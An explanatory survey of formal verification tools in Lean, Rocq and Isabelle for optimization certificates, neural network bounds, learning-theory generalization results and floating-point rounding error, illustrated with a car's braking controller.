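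In a convex problem, any point that meets these conditions is a minimum. The converse can fail. If the problem is to minimize x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only allowed point is 0, where the third condition becomes 1 + λ·0 = 0, which no λ satisfies. Slater's condition excludes such cases by requiring an allowed point that satisfies the inequality constraints strictly.

Mathlib has the older Lagrange multiplier theorem, for equality constraints. In late November 2026, Mathlib's *Lagrange multipliers* still listed the KKT theorem as a to-do. Optlib has weak duality and the KKT theorem under two constraint conditions other than Slater's, but the version with Slater's condition was unfinished in June. Two other Lean projects outside Mathlib cover more of the theory behind duality: *Convex Optimization Notes*, lecture notes with Lean proofs beside the text, and optpku's version of Rockafellar's textbook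 *Convex Analysis*.

The missing KKT theorem probably matters less for safety proofs than it seems. The theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers exist, but once a solver has found them, the proof needs only weak duality, which takes a few lines.

### Dual solutions as certificates

A small ReLU network shows how this works. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Taken separately, each term can be as large as 1, which gives a bound of 2. But both terms are convex, so on this interval each lies below the straight line between its end points:

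max(0, x) ≤ (1 + x)/2, max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two lines gives 1, the exact maximum. The certificate consists of the multipliers, here 1 and 1. For a real network, an outside solver may have to find thousands of them, while the proof assistant only multiplies and adds. The bound is valid but may be too loose to prove that the car is safe.

Solvers round their numbers, but this does little harm here because any nonnegative multiplier gives a valid bound. In the problem with x ≥ 1, using 1.99 instead of 2 lowers the bound from 1 to 0.999975. For sums of squares, rounding makes the identity false. *Lean-PEP* (Guo and Ang, 2026) describes two remedies. John Harrison's method in HOL Light turns the solver's decimals into exact fractions that satisfy the identity. ValidSDP, a tool for Coq, proves that the errors are too small to matter.

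*Verified reductions for optimization* (Bentkamp, Fernández Mir and Avigad, 2023) presents CvxLean, Lean's best-known tool for convex problems. CvxLean rewrites a problem into the form that solvers accept and proves that the two versions are equivalent. It then calls the solver MOSEK, whose answer is approximate and comes without a proof. *Verified Optimization* (2021) had proposed checking the answer in Lean using the dual solution. Reservoir's *CvxLean* page lists only one version of the package, which depends on a fixed revision of Mathlib, so combining it with newer projects would probably take some repair work.

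Guo and Ang use dual certificates to prove error bounds for optimization methods. They bound the worst-case error after two steps of the proximal gradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks. This error depends only on the function's values and slopes at a few points, so finding it is a finite optimization problem, whose dual solution proves a bound for every function of the given kind. Lean verified a bound of L times the squared starting distance times 62500/499999, or about 1/8. Optlib's general theorem gives a factor of 1/4 for two steps.

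A correct identity could still be about the wrong algorithm, so Lean-PEP also checks that the submitted inequalities describe the proximal gradient method. A separate Lean theorem connects those inequalities to actual runs of the method.

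## Neural networks and learning theory

To bound the car's brake force, an engineer needs a formal definition of the network and a proof about that network with its trained weights. Theorems in learning theory instead show that a network that makes few errors on its training examples will probably make few errors on new ones. Most of the Lean work on these tasks dates from 2025 and 2026 and is spread across separate projects.

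### A network as a function

A ReLU network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and replaces a negative sum with 0. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network with two such neurons, whose constants are zero. In Lean it could look like this:

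```
noncomputable def relu (z : ℝ) : ℝ := max 0 z

noncomputable def net (x₁ x₂ : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  2 * relu (x₂ - x₁) - relu (2 * x₁ + x₂)
```

For the inputs 1 and −1, the two neurons produce 0 and 1, so the output is −1.

Mathlib has everything this definition needs, but writing out a formula with thousands of weights by hand would be tedious. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) describes a Lean library in which users build a network from standard layers, much as they would in PyTorch, a popular program for training networks. The library turns the network into a graph of simple operations and defines the function that the graph computes.

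The type of each array includes its shape, just as the type of a physical quantity can include its units, so a layer that expects 64 inputs can't receive 63. Users can also choose the kind of number the graph uses. Real numbers are best for proofs, 32-bit numbers are best for running the network, and intervals give bounds on the output.

Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a second format and give the result to a separate verifier. George and colleagues warn that each conversion can change the function without causing an error. Suppose a table has one row per example and one column per output, and a program should add a different constant to each column. If the table is square, a faulty program can add the constants to the rows instead and still run. The verifier would then check a different network from the one that was trained. TorchLean avoids this by using one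 graph to run the network, calculate its derivatives and bound its output. But the proof that translation into a graph preserves the function covers only a restricted class of programs, and the optional code for graphics cards is unverified.

TorchLean also has a proof that backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a network's gradient, gives the right answer for any graph whose individual operations have correct derivative rules. Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill did something similar in 2017 with Certigrad, a training program they verified in an older version of Lean.

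Other theorems are about what networks can represent. TorchLean includes the universal approximation theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which guarantees that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it. According to Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues' *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), Bentkamp and colleagues began proving results of this kind in Isabelle in 2016. They showed that deep networks can represent certain functions with exponentially fewer resources than shallow ones.

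### Bounds for two neurons

Suppose that both inputs of the toy network lie between 0 and 1, and that its output must never exceed 1.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each part in turn:

1. The sum 2x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 3. It is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged.
2. The difference x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so after ReLU it lies between 0 and 1.
3. The output is therefore at least 2·0 − 3 = −3 and at most 2·1 − 0 = 2.

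These bounds are correct, but 2 is too high to prove the specification. The network could reach 2 only if x₂ were 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both neurons receive the same x₂, just as it doesn't track that x and 0.1x depend on the same x when a solver steps through a differential equation.

Linear bounds keep it, again by using the straight line between ReLU's end points. For z between a negative l and a positive u, this line gives

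relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l is −1 and u is 1, so relu(x₂ − x₁) is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The output is then at most

(x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 3x₁ ≤ 1.

This proves the specification, and the bound is exact because the inputs 0 and 1 give an output of 1. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU, which gives bounds in the other direction. The method, called CROWN, carries such lines through all the layers, and its variant α-CROWN searches for the best α for each neuron.

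TorchLean contains a proof that interval bounds enclose the true value at every node of a graph if the graph uses only supported operations. The proof goes through the nodes in order and shows that the bound on a node's output is correct whenever the bounds on its inputs are. George and colleagues also proved that the straight lines used to bound ReLU are valid.

### Certificates from outside verifiers

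Straight lines are often too loose for larger networks, so verifiers split the problem into cases. In the toy network only the neuron with input x₂ − x₁ can switch between on and off:

- **Off:** the neuron outputs 0, so the network's output is −(2x₁ + x₂), which is at most 0.
- **On:** the neuron outputs x₂ − x₁, so the network's output is 2(x₂ − x₁) − (2x₁ + x₂) = x₂ − 4x₁, which is at most 1.

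In each case, the network is a set of linear equations. To get the result for the second case, a checker multiplies one neuron's equation by 2 and the other's by −1, then adds both to the output equation. These multipliers are the certificate. By the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, suitable multipliers exist whenever a case is impossible.

Outside programs do the searching, as they do for Lyapunov functions. The verifier α,β-CROWN can also split the input region, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that it processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics card. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that such programs are so large that proving one correct would be nearly infeasible. Checking their certificates is more realistic.

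But the certificates can be huge, because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that the general problem is NP-complete. One bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a safe network is safe.

The certificate checker also has to be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker included with the verifier Marabou is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in the proof system Imandra, with exact arithmetic. They proved that the new checker uses the Farkas lemma correctly, that splitting a neuron into on and off cases misses no possibility, and that Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds are valid. They left a proof of the whole checker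 for later.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the new checker on 90 questions about a network that steers a small robot. Both checkers accepted all the certificates, but Marabou's own took about 0.05 seconds on average and the new one about 106 seconds. They attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the proofs easier, so a faster version may be possible.

### The largest networks so far

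TorchLean can also check certificates, in which an outside program supplies bounds for every node and Lean recalculates each one from the bounds before it. George and colleagues tested Lean's own bounds on 30 problems from the MNIST-FC benchmark, whose networks recognize handwritten digits and have a few hundred neurons in each layer. Interval bounds alone solved none of the problems, and linear bounds solved 6. An outside α-CROWN program solved 13, but its extra results count as verified only once Lean has checked them. The networks in the unsolved problems may still be safe, because the bounds may be too loose to prove it.

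Even the six successes are weaker than ordinary Lean theorems, because the Lean program used the processor's floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Lean's kernel can't verify that arithmetic.

The results were better for a much simpler model with no hidden layers that recognizes digits in 8-by-8-pixel images. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 of them, Lean's checker confirmed that the answer stays the same if every input changes by up to 0.02. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds.

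TorchLean can also run GPT-style language models and image generators. But running a model is much easier than bounding its output, and the networks whose bounds George and colleagues checked are tiny by comparison. Checking networks of that size may still be enough for the car, whose network is small and has only two inputs. The proofs by Daggitt and colleagues about a car in a crosswind and a medical device also involved small controllers.

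### How many examples are enough

Training picks a network because it does well on the training examples, so it may pick one that did well only by chance. The simplest generalization theorem bounds this risk using the number of networks that training could have picked.

Let H be a finite set of networks and |H| its size. A network's training error is the share of the n training examples that it gets wrong, and its true error is its chance of getting a new example wrong. The training examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the new ones.

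1. Take one network, chosen before anyone has seen the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its two errors differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
2. The chance that this happens for at least one network in H is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 2|H|e^(−2nε²).
3. This is at most δ if

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that training error and true error differ by less than ε for every network in H, including the one training produces.

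A network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each has 8,000 bits, so |H| is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ and ln|H| is about 5,545. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 1.11 million examples, or roughly 1,100 per weight. A network with a billion such weights would need about 1.1 trillion.

If a network is already trained, an engineer can get the same guarantee with far less data by testing it on examples not used in training. In that case |H| is 1, and about 1,060 examples are enough. Generalization theorems are therefore more useful for understanding why learning works than for certifying one finished network.

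Sonoda and colleagues report that Bagnall and Stewart proved such a bound in Coq in 2019. The proof was part of MLCert, a system that Bagnall and Stewart used to certify the performance of small networks.

### Infinitely many networks

If the weights are real numbers, H is infinite and the formula is useless. Learning theorists then measure how flexible H is instead of counting its members. Sonoda and colleagues formalized one such measure, the Rademacher complexity, in Lean.

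Toss a coin for each of n examples x₁, …, xₙ, and let σₖ be 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The complexity of a set of functions on these examples is the average, over all possible tosses, of

sup |(σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ))/n|,

where sup stands for the largest value over all f in the set (or the least upper bound, if there is no largest value). It measures how well the functions can match pure noise. If the set contains only the constant function 1 and there are two examples, the value is 1 when the coins agree and 0 when they don't, so the complexity is ½. If the functions can produce every pattern of 1 and −1, the complexity is 1. A good fit to the training data then means nothing, because some function would have fitted any data.

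Let R be the average complexity over random samples of size n, and suppose that no function in the set has an absolute value above b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of every function over the examples is then within

2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

of its true average. To get a bound on errors, the user applies this to functions that measure the loss.

The proof first compares the sample with an imaginary second sample, and randomly swapping examples between the two produces the coin tosses. It then uses McDiarmid's inequality, which applies because replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 2b/n. Isabelle already had this inequality, but Sonoda and colleagues had to prove it in Lean.

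They also bounded the complexity of linear predictors, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If the weight vector has length at most W and the input vector has length at most X, then R is at most XW/√n. This limit depends on the weights only through W, so the number of weights doesn't matter. With X = W = b = 1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05.

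Sonoda and colleagues devoted much of their work to measurability, a difficulty that textbooks often skip. The largest gap over an uncountable set of functions may not be measurable, in which case it has no well-defined probability distribution. They assume that a function's output changes continuously with its weights, which lets them replace the set with a countable subset. This assumption fails for yes-or-no classifiers, because their outputs jump as the weights change.

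*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) concerns the critical event in symmetrization, that some classifier does much worse on the second sample than on the first. Gupta proved in Lean that this event has a well-defined probability if the classifier's output depends measurably on its weights and input together, as it does for ordinary networks.

This closes a gap in a standard proof about the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. Classifiers that label points on a line positive above some threshold have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Tassarotti and colleagues had proved in Lean in 2021 that this class is learnable. The general theorem is that every class with finite VC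 dimension is learnable.

### Two large libraries and a plan

*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) presents a larger Lean library for learning theory, with about 30,000 lines. It includes a theorem that a function of independent normal variables stays close to its average, however many variables there are, as long as its rate of change is bounded. It also includes Dudley's theorem, which relies on approximating an infinite set by finite ones at finer and finer scales. Zhang and colleagues apply these results to linear regression, where they get sharper bounds by considering only functions close to the best one instead of covering the whole set.

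Zhang and colleagues designed the proofs and had the AI system Claude Code write them, which took about 500 hours of supervised work. Sonoda and colleagues spent more than two years on their project, mostly writing proofs by hand. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AI systems improved a great deal in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues describe their library as built from scratch, but Sonoda and colleagues note that it started with a small amount of existing code, some of it theirs.

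Both libraries contain a version of Dudley's theorem, and their worked examples are linear models. An engineer who wanted a generalization bound for the car's network would still have to prove a bound on the complexity of such networks.

Lean Machine Learning is a project to build a shared library of human-checked definitions that AI systems can use without getting the basics wrong. It already has a framework for randomized algorithms and some results about bandits, problems in which a program learns which of several options gives the best reward. The plan schedules learnability, Rademacher complexity and other generalization bounds for the second year and deep learning for the third.

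Researchers have started to formally check their own new results in learning theory. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) comes with about 4,500 lines of Lean. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) includes formal proofs of exact formulas for how many mistakes a learner must make. Others assume the theory that the libraries lack. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) is about AI coding systems that improve themselves. Its Lean proofs use no extra axioms, but its generalization theorem takes the standard margin bound as a hypothesis.

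### Images, icy roads and language models

A verifier could in principle bound the output of the car's network for every possible distance and speed. This isn't possible for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images, because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Engineers instead prove that the answer stays the same for small changes to known images, as in the test with the digits. These proofs might not cover an image of a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, because it could differ too much from every known image.

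Generalization bounds cover new images only if they come from the same distribution as the training examples. If all the training data came from dry roads, the bound doesn't apply on ice. Readings from a single drive also aren't independent, so a million of them may carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent examples. Even where the bound applies, it limits only the average error, and a brake controller that is wrong 5% of the time is dangerous.

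Desmartin and colleagues list missing specifications among the main challenges for neural network verification. The specification for a digit classifier is easy to write: the right digit must score higher than the other nine. For a large language model, writing the specification is a harder problem than dealing with the size of the network. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful or dishonest answer that covers what people mean by those words, so even with a complete library and a perfect verifier, an engineer wouldn't know which theorem to prove.

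## Real numbers in proofs and floating-point numbers in programs

A proof about the car's small network or its brakes is usually about real numbers, most of which have infinitely many digits, but the car's processor stores each number in 32 or 64 bits. An engineer therefore has to prove that the rounded function on the chip stays close enough to the ideal one in the theorem.

### Why Lean can't run Mathlib's real numbers

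A Cauchy sequence is one whose terms eventually stay as close together as anyone likes. For example, the fractions 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … form a Cauchy sequence that approaches √2. Mathlib's *Real numbers from Cauchy sequences* defines a real number as a class of Cauchy sequences of fractions, where two sequences are in the same class if the difference between them shrinks to zero. The sequences 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … and 1, 1, 1, … both represent the number 1. The basic rules of arithmetic for real numbers then follow easily from those for fractions. In the thread *definition of R*, started by Huỳnh (2021), Kevin Buzzard explains that the choice of definition doesn't matter to mathematicians, who only use the rules.

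The definition does matter for running programs, because no program can decide whether any two given sequences represent the same real number. Take any program P, and let the n-th term of a sequence be 0 if P is still running after n steps and 1/2ᵏ if P stopped at some step k ≤ n. Each term is easy to compute. The sequence converges to 0 if and only if P never stops, so a general test for x = 0, or one for x ≤ 0, would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

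Mathlib uses the axiom of choice to define comparisons anyway. A rule that brakes at 5 meters per second squared once the car needs all the remaining distance d to stop could look like this:

```
noncomputable def brake (d v : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  if d ≤ v ^ 2 / 10 then 5 else 0

#eval brake 40 20                 -- rejected

example : brake 40 20 = 5 := by   -- accepted
  norm_num [brake]
```

Lean produces no code for a noncomputable definition, so the `#eval` command can't compute its value. Lean can still prove that the value is 5, because 40 ≤ 20²/10 follows from the rules for real numbers.

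Division is also noncomputable. Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0, so dividing by x requires testing whether x is 0. Mathlib marks rounding down to a whole number as noncomputable too. A program that has read any finite number of terms of the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … can't tell whether the whole part of the limit is 0 or 1.

Lean can run the same braking rule on fractions. But √2 and most values of the sine aren't fractions, and exact fractions quickly become very long. Squaring a fraction roughly doubles its number of digits, so squaring 1/3 thirty times gives a denominator with about 500 million digits.

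### Constructive numbers, intervals and refinement

C-CoRN, a library for Rocq, represents a real number as a program that takes a tolerance and returns a fraction within that tolerance of the number. To compute x + y to within 0.01, the program for the sum computes x and y to within 0.005 each and adds the results. Users can run every function on these constructive real numbers.

A program still can't compare two real numbers in general, but it can always perform a weaker test. For any x, it can establish either that x is above 40 or that x is below 41, by computing x to within 0.25 and checking whether the result is above 40.5. A controller could therefore brake below 41 meters and release the brake above 40, with either choice allowed in between. It needs some overlap anyway because the sensor is imprecise. The larger problem is that constructive analysis is a separate theory, so theorems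 from Mathlib don't carry over automatically. For example, in classical analysis a continuous function that goes from negative to positive has a zero, but no general program can find one exactly. The calculations are also slow.

Interval arithmetic keeps ordinary real numbers in the theorem and computes only with fractions that bound them above and below. For instance, a proof that e < 3 can start from the series e = 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + …. The terms shown add up to 65/24. The rest starts with 1/120, and each later term is at most a sixth of the one before, so the rest adds up to at most 1/100. This puts e between 2.708 and 2.719.

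Rocq's users have long had a tactic for such proofs, CoqInterval, and *coq-interval* (2026) lists a version from February. In Isabelle, *Taylor Models* provides verified polynomial approximations with error bounds, which reduce the overestimates caused by a variable appearing more than once. Lean now has a similar tactic, LeanCert. It can prove that eˣ·cos x ≤ 3 for every x between 0 and 1, or that x² = 2 has exactly one solution between 1 and 2. It searches for a certificate, and a Lean theorem guarantees that whatever its checker accepts is true. If the search fails, the claim may still be true, and the user can try smaller intervals or more terms of a series.

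Outside programs can also do the interval calculations, but Lean doesn't always check their results. *DSLean* (2026) describes a tactic that gets a Rocq proof from the tool Gappa and translates it into a Lean proof without extra axioms. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) instead relies on Arb, a library for interval calculations, to supply numerical bounds while Lean checks the logic, so Lean wouldn't detect an error in Arb.

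An engineer can also keep the noncomputable function as the specification, write a separate program, and prove that the program refines it, meaning that its results agree with the ideal ones as closely as the theorem requires. With the proof left off, the braking rule on fractions would need this:

```
def brakeQ (d v : ℚ) : ℚ :=
  if d ≤ v ^ 2 / 10 then 5 else 0

theorem brakeQ_refines (d v : ℚ) :
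  (brakeQ d v : ℝ) = brake d v
```

Fractions give exact agreement with the ideal rule. A program that rounds can't guarantee even approximate agreement, because a tiny error in d near the threshold can change the output from 5 to 0. The engineer could instead make the program brake slightly early and prove only that it brakes whenever the ideal rule does, which is enough for safety.

### Trusting compiled code

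Checking a large certificate can take millions of arithmetic operations. Lean's kernel can do them, but slowly. The tactic native_decide instead compiles the check into machine code, runs it and, if the answer is "true", adds that answer as an axiom.

According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust Lean's compiler, its runtime (written in C++) and the program that generates machine code, normally LLVM. All of these are much larger than the kernel. An error in any of them could produce a false axiom.

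Until early 2026, all these proofs depended on one general axiom about compiled code. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced that each computed result would become its own axiom, so a theorem's list of axioms now shows exactly which calculations it depends on. Wang and colleagues' theorem about the Lorenz equations has seven extra axioms. Three are about how nearly the approximate solution satisfies the equations, three bound the size of that solution, and one is about a matrix of derivatives. Anyone who doubts these axioms can repeat the seven calculations with other software.

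Lean's kernel can do some large calculations without compiled code. *Unimodality of Forest Independence Polynomials* (2026) describes a proof in which the kernel evaluates the finite checks, using intervals whose endpoints have 64 binary digits after the point. LeanCert offers both methods and uses compiled code by default because it is faster.

This extra trust is probably acceptable for a safety proof. If the car's controller is a compiled Lean program, its engineers already trust the same compiler. But they should keep the list of calculations short enough for someone to repeat them independently.

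### How floating-point numbers round

Most programs use floating-point numbers. A 64-bit one has the form ±m·2^q, where m is a whole number below 2⁵³ and q is a whole number in a limited range. The gap between neighboring numbers widens as they get further from zero. It is 2⁻⁵² just above 1 and 2⁻⁴⁷ between 32 and 64.

After each basic operation, the processor rounds the exact result to the nearest available number, and in case of a tie it chooses the one with even m. This changes m by at most ½. Outside the range closest to zero, m is at least 2⁵², so the relative change is at most ½ divided by 2⁵². If ∘ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and fl for the computed result, then

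fl(a∘b) = (a∘b)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1·10⁻¹⁶.

Numerical analysts call this the standard model. It has exceptions:

- **Underflow:** 10⁻²⁰⁰ times 10⁻²⁰⁰ rounds to 0, so δ is −1. Below about 2·10⁻³⁰⁸, only the absolute error has a useful bound.
- **Overflow:** 10²⁰⁰ times 10²⁰⁰ is too large for the format, and the result is a special value, infinity.
- **Undefined results:** 0 divided by 0 gives NaN, "not a number".

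Undefined results can be dangerous. *Floating-Point Numbers* in The Lean Language Reference explains that every comparison involving NaN is false, even the test of whether NaN equals itself. If a faulty sensor calculation makes the distance d NaN, the test d ≤ v²/10 is false and the car doesn't brake. If the program instead lets the car coast only when d > v²/10, the car brakes. Over the real numbers the two rules are the same function, so a proof about real numbers can't distinguish them.

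A small error in each operation doesn't guarantee a small error in the result. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) gives an example in a 24-bit format, where a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1. The exact value of ax + b is −2⁻¹⁸. If the processor rounds the product before adding b, the product becomes 1 and the result is 0. An instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding gives the right answer. Some compilers switch between the two methods to make a program faster, so a proof has to specify which one the machine uses.

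### Flocq, Gappa and Lean's Float

The main Rocq library for rounding is Flocq, which covers formats of any base and precision. Most later Rocq work on floating point, including CoqInterval, uses it. Gappa, from the same group, automatically finds bounds for particular expressions. *Certification of bounds on expressions involving rounded operators* (Daumas and Melquiond) describes how Gappa generates, for each bound, a theorem and a proof that Coq (now Rocq) or HOL Light can check.

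*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) compares Gappa with three similar tools. All four handle a fixed sequence of operations, or loops with a known limit on the number of iterations. One of them, PRECiSA, also covers cases where rounding makes a program take the wrong branch, as could happen with the braking rule. Other Rocq libraries connect error bounds to C code. One group used this approach to verify the Jacobi method for linear equations, including the test for when to stop.

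Lean was far behind until recently. It treated its floating-point type, Float, as opaque, so the kernel couldn't prove anything about Float arithmetic. In February 2026, *DSLean* used Gappa only for exact arithmetic, because Lean lacked developed results about floating point.

Float has had a formal definition since the August 10 release described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). For example, Lean can now prove that 0.1 + 0.2 is not equal to 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic. The two values differ because none of these decimals has an exact binary form and the rounding errors don't match. The definition covers the four basic operations, square roots, comparisons and many conversions. Sine is still opaque, so even proving that the computed sine of 0 is 0 requires compiled code and an extra axiom.

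Compiled programs do floating-point arithmetic with the processor's own instructions, because running the formal definition would be slow. Lean's developers have tested extensively that the two agree but have not proved it. They also advise against building a large theory directly on the definition, and want others to write separate libraries and prove that the operations in them match it.

Three Lean libraries for floating point appeared in 2026. *FLoPS* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) formalizes an upcoming standard for the low-precision formats used in machine learning. A library by M. A. Tunnell covers the usual 32-bit and 64-bit formats and includes error bounds for sums and dot products. FloatLib covers the widest range of formats. George and colleagues proved the bound 2⁻⁵³ as a special case of a theorem about any precision, with underflow excluded. They also proved that the library's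 fast routines give the same result as a slower specification on every input, including infinity and NaN. FloatLib's link to Lean's own Float covers only some operations, including square roots and the addition and subtraction of finite numbers.

### Euler's method and the step that is too small

Rounding is only one source of error when a program solves a differential equation. Euler's method replaces y′ = f(y) with short straight steps of length h:

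yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h·f(yₙ).

Let eₙ be the error after n steps. Suppose that f is Lipschitz with constant K > 0, that the second derivative of the true solution is at most M, and that the computed values are at most Y in size. Write u for 2⁻⁵³. Then, apart from much smaller rounding errors in h·f(yₙ),

eₙ₊₁ ≤ (1 + hK)eₙ + h²M/2 + uY.

The first term is the old error, which the step can magnify. The second comes from Taylor's theorem, because the true path curves away from the straight step. The third comes from rounding the sum. Reaching time T takes T/h steps, and adding up their errors gives

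e ≤ ((e^(KT) − 1)/K) · (hM/2 + uY/h).

The factor in front also appears in Grönwall's inequality. Smaller steps reduce the method's own error, hM/2, but require more additions and so more rounding. If the factor in front is 1, M = 2 and Y = 1, the bound is h + u/h:

| Step h | Method error | Rounding error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1·10⁻¹² | 1.0·10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1·10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0·10⁻⁶ |
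| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1·10⁻⁸ | 2.1·10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1·10⁻⁶ | 1.1·10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1.1·10⁻⁴ | 1.1·10⁻⁴ |

The guaranteed error bound is smallest at a step of about 10⁻⁸ and grows for smaller steps. In practice many rounding errors cancel, so the actual error may keep falling below that step size, but a safety proof has to cover the worst case. At h = 10⁻¹⁷, the method fails completely. If y starts at 1 and should fall at a rate of 1, each step computes 1 − 10⁻¹⁷, which rounds to 1, so y never changes.

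Cheap processors often use 32-bit numbers, for which u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6·10⁻⁸. The best step is then about 0.00024, and the bound is about 0.0005. A simulation with 10,000 steps per second has a step of 0.0001, which is already smaller than the best step. Using a more accurate method works better than using smaller steps. With 64-bit numbers and a method whose error is h⁴, a step of about 0.0005 reduces the bound to roughly 3·10⁻¹³.

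None of this would appear in a theorem about the exact method, because in exact arithmetic the error keeps falling as h shrinks. Immler's solver in Isabelle avoids the problem by including both kinds of error in the regions it computes.

### A verified program for the wave equation

In a Rocq proof published in 2013, Sylvie Boldo and five colleagues bounded both errors for a C program that simulates a vibrating string with fixed ends. The program divides the string into small pieces and time into small steps, and computes each new position from three neighboring positions at the current time and one at the previous time.

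They proved that the method's error is at most a constant times Δx² + Δt², where Δx is the length of a piece and Δt is the time step. The proof requires the time step to be short enough that a wave can't cross a piece in one step. They assumed that a smooth exact solution exists.

Rounding error was harder to bound. Each new position is a combination of four old ones, and if their errors add up in the worst way, the error can triple at every step. A bound that assumed this would be useless after 100 steps. Boldo and her colleagues instead followed each rounding error separately. Each one spreads along the string like a small wave, and much of it cancels. This gave a bound after k steps proportional to k²·2⁻⁵³, which is about 10⁻¹⁰ for k = 1,000.

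The proof uses Gappa for the rounding error of a single step, Rocq for the rest of the mathematics, and a tool for analyzing C programs to connect both to the code. The program has only a few dozen lines, and its equation is among the simplest in physics. But the proof shows that an engineer can get a guarantee about real code, and that the best bound may come from understanding the physics of the problem rather than from general tools.

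### Networks that pass over the reals and fail on the chip

Many neural network verifiers either prove theorems about real numbers or use floating-point arithmetic without accounting for rounding errors. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that a network verified this way can still be unsafe. They tested image classifiers with a verifier meant to determine exactly whether a small change to an image could alter its classification. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier only just accepted it as safe, then searched for a tiny change that would alter the classification with the help of rounding errors. For some images, they found a change that the verifier had ruled out but that made the running network give the wrong answer. They also built a network with weights chosen to exploit rounding and make a different kind of verifier give wrong results.

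These failures occur where the proof has almost no margin, so an engineer can prevent them by leaving a larger one. The toy network with two neurons takes inputs between 0 and 1 and computes 2·relu(x₂ − x₁) − relu(2x₁ + x₂). Its exact output is at most 1, and the specification allows 1.5. With 32-bit numbers, rounding x₂ − x₁ causes an error of at most u, which the factor 2 doubles. Rounding 2x₁ + x₂, which is at most 3, adds at most 3u, and the final subtraction adds about 3u. The total error is about 8u, or 5·10⁻⁷, while the margin is 0.5.

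Rounding error uses up margins faster in large networks. For a neuron that adds n products, the standard error bound is about n·u times the sum of the products' sizes, where u is the largest relative error from rounding one number. With 1,000 inputs and 32-bit numbers, the bound is 0.006% of that sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, u is 2⁻⁸, so with 256 inputs the bound is as large as the sum and gives no useful guarantee. Hardware often adds the products in a more precise format for this reason, and a proof would have to account for the change in precision.

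TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* separates four versions of a network: one over the real numbers, one that rounds each real result to the 32-bit grid, one that works on the exact bits, and the code that runs on the machine. An engineer has to connect each version to the next. For code on a graphics card, the last connection is an assumption or needs a certificate.

### The numerical analysis that Mathlib lacks

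Numerical analysis is the study of errors like these. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched Mathlib's roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in October 2026 for results about limited precision, sensitivity to errors, stability or the convergence of numerical methods. They found 13, all in two files, one on an experimental model of floating point and the other on the trapezoidal rule, which estimates an integral by adding up the areas of thin strips. Another 104 results were about matrix algorithms, but in exact arithmetic, so Mathlib has almost nothing on how errors grow when a program solves linear equations or steps through a differential equation. Other systems have more, but not much. By the same group's count, 12 of the 1,040 entries in Isabelle's archive and 19 of 593 Rocq packages are about numerical methods.

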